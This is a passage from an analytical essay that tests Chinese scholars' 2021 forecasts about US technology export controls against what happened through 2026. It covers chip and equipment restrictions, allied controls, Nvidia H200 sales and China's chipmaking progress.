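Biden also wanted to spend more at home, which Yin and Liu call putting America's own house in order. Huang reports that planned federal spending on research and development fell under Trump from $151.2 billion for 2018 to $142.2 billion for 2021, though spending on artificial intelligence rose, and that Biden proposed $171.2 billion in his first budget. Liu Jin's (刘锦) study of Biden's "graded" technology strategy, *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点* (2024), puts the 2024 figure at $210 billion. Liu Jin argues that Biden shifted the emphasis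 from weakening others to strengthening the United States, while Huang thinks he intensified both. The lists of Chinese companies kept growing along with the research budget, which supports Huang's view.

### Comprehensive or selective?

The two 2021 articles differ somewhat on where US restrictions were heading. The governance article predicts "comprehensive" control of emerging technologies, while the alliance article, published a few months later, predicts selective decoupling. Yin and Liu do not explain the difference. They may have changed their minds as Biden's first documents came out. The two views could also be compatible if "comprehensive" refers to the range of tools and "selective" to the range of technologies, since a government can use licences, investment screening, visas and pressure on allies together to guard a few technologies.

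In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society, Triolo argues that the yard of restricted technologies has grown since 2022 to include large parts of the chip and advanced computing industries. The earlier article's word fits that outcome better than the later article's, even though "small yard" remained the official phrase.

Both articles treat export controls as a single category, and neither analyzes the Entity List. This is a serious gap in an account of how the tools changed, because the list restricts sales to particular companies, while the yard restricts sales of particular technologies. Huawei's listing covered even ordinary chips that other Chinese companies could still buy. A control on a technology blocks sales even to companies that have done nothing wrong.

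Washington continued to use both methods. Liu Zhikuo and Lu, whose data on US sanctions lists run to 2024, find that listings of Chinese targets have expanded rapidly since the trade war began in 2018 and increasingly cover strategic high-tech companies. Yin and Liu wrote in 2021 that Biden meant to leave most technologies open to trade, but they did not mention that a listed company could lose access to those technologies too.

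## What Liu expected the restrictions to achieve, and what happened

Yin and Liu end their alliance article by predicting that a US technology alliance, once built, would seriously disrupt China's normal technological development. No T-10 or T-12 was ever formed, so the record since 2021 shows the effects of a looser arrangement, in which a few allies partly copied American controls. Most of those controls came after Yin and Liu wrote the article.

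They expected other countries to suffer too. They cite a US Chamber of Commerce report warning that overly broad restrictions could weaken American productivity and eventually security. Countries outside the alliance would have to consider a future in which technological leaders kept the benefits, laggards became marginal, and the leaders jointly punished anyone who challenged them.

Their advice to China comes mainly from the governance article, which says China should invest in basic research and talent, protect the intellectual property of foreign investors, and build shared interests with other countries. This follows from their view that technology spreads through trade. A foreign company that trusts China with its designs has a reason to stay and to lobby its own government against restrictions. Basic research gives China a fallback if that lobbying fails.

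### The controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told a House subcommittee in November 2025 that the equipment rules work in layers (McGuire 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*). Some tools may not go to any factory in China. Factories that make advanced chips may not receive any American tools, even ordinary ones, and Americans may not service their machines. Most Chinese toolmakers are also on the Entity List, which cuts them off from American parts. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. For processors, "advanced" means 14 or 16 nanometres and below.

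The first version had weaknesses. It limited AI chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* notes that manufacturers could understate that speed or make it adjustable after sale. Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, after Japan and the Netherlands had brought in their own equipment controls that year.

In December 2024 the Biden administration applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. It had learned that overseas subsidiaries of American and allied companies were selling listed Chinese factories tools that their parent companies could not sell them. The new rule covers a foreign-made tool if it has any American content or contains a chip made with American technology, as practically every modern tool does. But the rule exempts equipment from 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

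Donald Trump's second administration has both tightened and loosened the restrictions. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. This would have closed a large gap. McGuire names unlisted factories affiliated with Huawei, some of them across the street from listed ones. Six weeks later, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China responded by suspending its own controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

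Trump also agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia, and in January 2026 officials began reviewing applications one by one. Other decisions tightened the restrictions. McGuire had called for Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, to be listed because it was developing 7-nanometre chips, and in 2026 Washington took measures against Hua Hong. That November the Commerce Department also introduced controls on data centres abroad that rent out computing power to Chinese companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the purpose was to stop customers from getting round the limits on chip shipments.

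### Companies want the sales

Yin and Liu saw four limits on what Washington could do. In the governance article, they point to a conflict between US companies, which want income from exports, and the US government, which wants a relative advantage over China.

The record supports them. The three leading American toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024, and McGuire puts China's share of revenue at about 40% for every major equipment maker. Companies plainly used the sales through overseas subsidiaries to work around a policy they disliked. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the government eased the H200 rules, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

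But the two interests can align. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) argues that sales to China pay for American research and deny Chinese chipmakers the customers they need to grow. If that is right, export income is one source of relative advantage.

Yin and Liu did not anticipate that Beijing might reject the chips. In July 2026, the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, but most of each buyer's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, still had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

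Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong at the time because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Yin and Liu describe China as wanting American technology and the United States as withholding it, but those roles had partly reversed for the H200.

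### Allies want a say

The second limit was Europe's wish for "open strategic autonomy", meaning the freedom to cooperate widely while making its own strategic decisions. Yin and Liu noted that the American plans gave seats to a few leading EU members but left the EU itself without a vote. They also took a December 2020 declaration to mean that the EU would spend €145 billion on semiconductors within two or three years. That sum was for Europe's whole digital transition, so they greatly overstated Europe's ambitions in chips.

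The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 are the best test of the forecast. Both governments cooperated, which counts against any strong version of it, but they kept considerable freedom. They still allow sales to China of some deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the main tools for printing chip patterns. They largely do not restrict servicing, and McGuire doubts that China could keep these machines running without ASML's help. They also let their companies sell most parts to Chinese toolmakers.

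ASML and Tokyo Electron profited from the difference. Between 2022 and 2024 they more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American companies could not freely supply, while their total revenue from China grew by 50%. Yin and Liu reported a European complaint about exemptions, but in chipmaking equipment the Americans have the stronger case for complaint.

CEPA's *Export Controls* quotes transatlantic trade associations as saying that American rules that reach across borders discourage European companies from working with American ones and give them a reason to avoid American technology. McGuire would tighten the rules further by suspending the 33 exemptions until each ally adopts controls equal to the American ones. In August 2026, the introduction to the Chinese version of Clague's "Are US export controls on tech failing?" cited press reports that Washington was planning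 to force the Dutch to stop selling China nearly all types of chipmaking equipment. If it does, the clash over autonomy that Yin and Liu predicted will become much sharper.

### A small club and the countries outside it

The third limit was a dilemma about the alliance's size. A small alliance could guard its technology closely but would leave out countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya. Expanding it would represent more of the world, but members would disagree about what technology is for and spread their resources too thinly.

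Washington built a smaller arrangement than any of the plans proposed. Its equipment controls depend mainly on three countries, and elsewhere it has relied on bilateral pressure. Clague reports that US trade agreements with Southeast Asian countries now require those countries to follow American export controls and enforce them better at home.

The rule of November 2026 goes further. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the items might end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption if the seller reports the transaction. A Brazilian company building a data centre may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can buy without one. The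 rule brings Indonesia and Brazil, two of the three countries that Yin and Liu named as outsiders, into the system as places to police.

This fits fairly well with the forecast of a deeper divide between leaders and laggards. But countries outside the club can also turn to China. Clague mentions a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that costs less to use than Anthropic's best and is reportedly almost as capable. A government that can't get enough American chips may still have access to Chinese AI, so the restrictions could push it towards China without making it fall behind.

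China also has its own export controls. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that Beijing began requiring licenses for exports of several rare earths, metals that many industries need, after Trump's tariffs of April 2025, and stopped exporting them altogether in mid-May. The stoppage applied to every country. It gave Beijing a strong bargaining position against Washington, but it fit poorly with Yin and Liu's advice to build shared interests abroad.

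### Partners could not rely on an election

Yin and Liu's doubts about American reliability have held up best. In 2021 they noted that Trump was again active in politics and that the Democrats were not certain to stay in power. They also quoted Jake Sullivan's admission that two or three years might not be enough to change how allies saw the United States.

Clague, drawing on the work of Maria Shagina, writes that the Trump administration, in office since January 2025, increasingly uses export controls as bargaining chips as well as security tools. The clearest example is the rule on affiliates, which was suspended as part of a trade with Beijing. If Washington might lift its own restrictions in exchange for rare earths, an ally has reason to hesitate when Washington asks it to give up Chinese customers permanently.

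Despite the change of president, the main equipment controls of 2022 to 2024 were still in force when McGuire testified, ten months into Trump's term. Allies could expect the United States to keep opposing China's advanced chipmaking, but they had much less idea which rules would be in force a year later.

### Did the controls disrupt China's progress?

Some of the evidence concerns measures that Yin and Liu could have examined in 2021. The first Trump administration put the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018, and McGuire says the company nearly went out of business. The administration added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2020. The Dutch refusal since 2019 to sell China extreme ultraviolet machines probably mattered most. McGuire said in 2025 that China still could not make 5-nanometre chips without them. This evidence directly supports the claim that restrictions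 under Trump could cause serious disruption.

The evidence on the later controls is mixed. *Protecting the Foundation* makes the case that they work:

| Measure | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag in making advanced processors | Two generations in 2019 | Three generations in 2025 |
| Best Chinese AI chip compared with the best American one | 20% of the processing power in 2025 | 4% by the end of 2027, on the companies' published plans |
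| Chinese purchases of ASML's immersion lithography machines | 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022 | 90 in 2024 |

McGuire had helped to design the policy and wanted Congress to tighten it, so these figures come from an advocate. They are still hard to dismiss, especially given an estimate that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. The last row of the table is less favourable to McGuire's side, because China bought the machines while it could, and they are likely to form the core of its AI chip production.

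Early reports of Chinese defeat were also premature. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for China policy, collects descriptions of Huawei as "crippled", "kneecapped" and "decimated". In September 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well beyond the threshold in the American rules. In May 2026 it announced a technique called LogicFolding for making advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet machines. But outsiders cannot tell from an announcement how many good chips a factory can produce, and McGuire's argument is largely about quantity.

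Critics of the controls say they have pushed China to build its own industry faster. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, replies that Beijing has been investing heavily in chips since 2014. That is good evidence that the controls did not start the effort, but it does not show what Chinese customers would have done without them. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese companies are switching to domestic suppliers of ordinary chips partly to protect themselves against further restrictions, though government pressure and better Chinese products also play a part.

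The same study cites a projection that Chinese companies would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. This is weak evidence that the controls failed, because a domestic supplier's share will rise whenever its foreign competitor can't sell, even if its chips are worse. China's gains are clearer in ordinary chips, where McGuire puts its share of world production at 34% in 2023 and expects it to reach 47% by 2027.

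Analysts also disagree over how much chips matter. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the policy rests on an outdated, hardware-centred view of AI and that smuggling has weakened it. Developers can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, at a higher cost. A country can therefore fall further behind in chips while staying fairly close in AI, which was roughly China's position in late 2026.

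The costs to American companies that Yin and Liu expected are real, but harder to see in the sales figures because Chinese stockpiling kept equipment orders high. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites New York Fed research finding that American companies affected by the controls became less likely to take on Chinese customers the controls did not target, and did not make up for this with new partners in allied countries.

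Clague adds a drawback of the restrictions that Yin and Liu did not consider. If China had relied more on American technology, Washington would have had more to bargain with. But China would have noticed this too. Using a country's dependence as a threat gives that country a reason to end that dependence, and Beijing's limits on the H200 suggest that it already thinks this way.

Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. That seems about right. "Serious disruption" fairly describes what happened to China's most advanced chipmaking, but it exaggerates the effect on Chinese technology as a whole.

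### Resilient measures and doubts about technology

Two forecasts in the governance article have fared worse. Yin and Liu thought that resilient measures might displace rigid legal controls, but the United States used both in 2022. The CHIPS and Science Act of August, a very large resilient measure, included about $39 billion to support chip factories in the United States, and the October controls followed. Wessner also wants to combine targeted restrictions with investment.

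Yin and Liu should have doubted this forecast, given their own account of American motives. A new factory in Arizona does not stop a Chinese company from buying a lithography machine, so a government that wants to hold China back still needs the rigid controls, however resilient its own economy becomes. In June 2026 officials told Anthropic, an American company, that export controls would apply to its newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Suspending the affiliates rule was flexible, but it was a bargain with Beijing and had little to do with resilience.

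Liu also forecast that growing scepticism about technology would restrain its military use, and there were some grounds for this in early 2021. The alliance article contrasts the "technological optimism" of the Trump years with Biden's choice of a sociologist, Alondra Nelson, for a senior White House science post concerned with technology's effects on society. The Pentagon did keep a requirement that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before they are developed and used.

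But the Pentagon also wanted many more autonomous systems. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap ones within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said the programme was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons, which it had made after its employees protested against a Pentagon contract.
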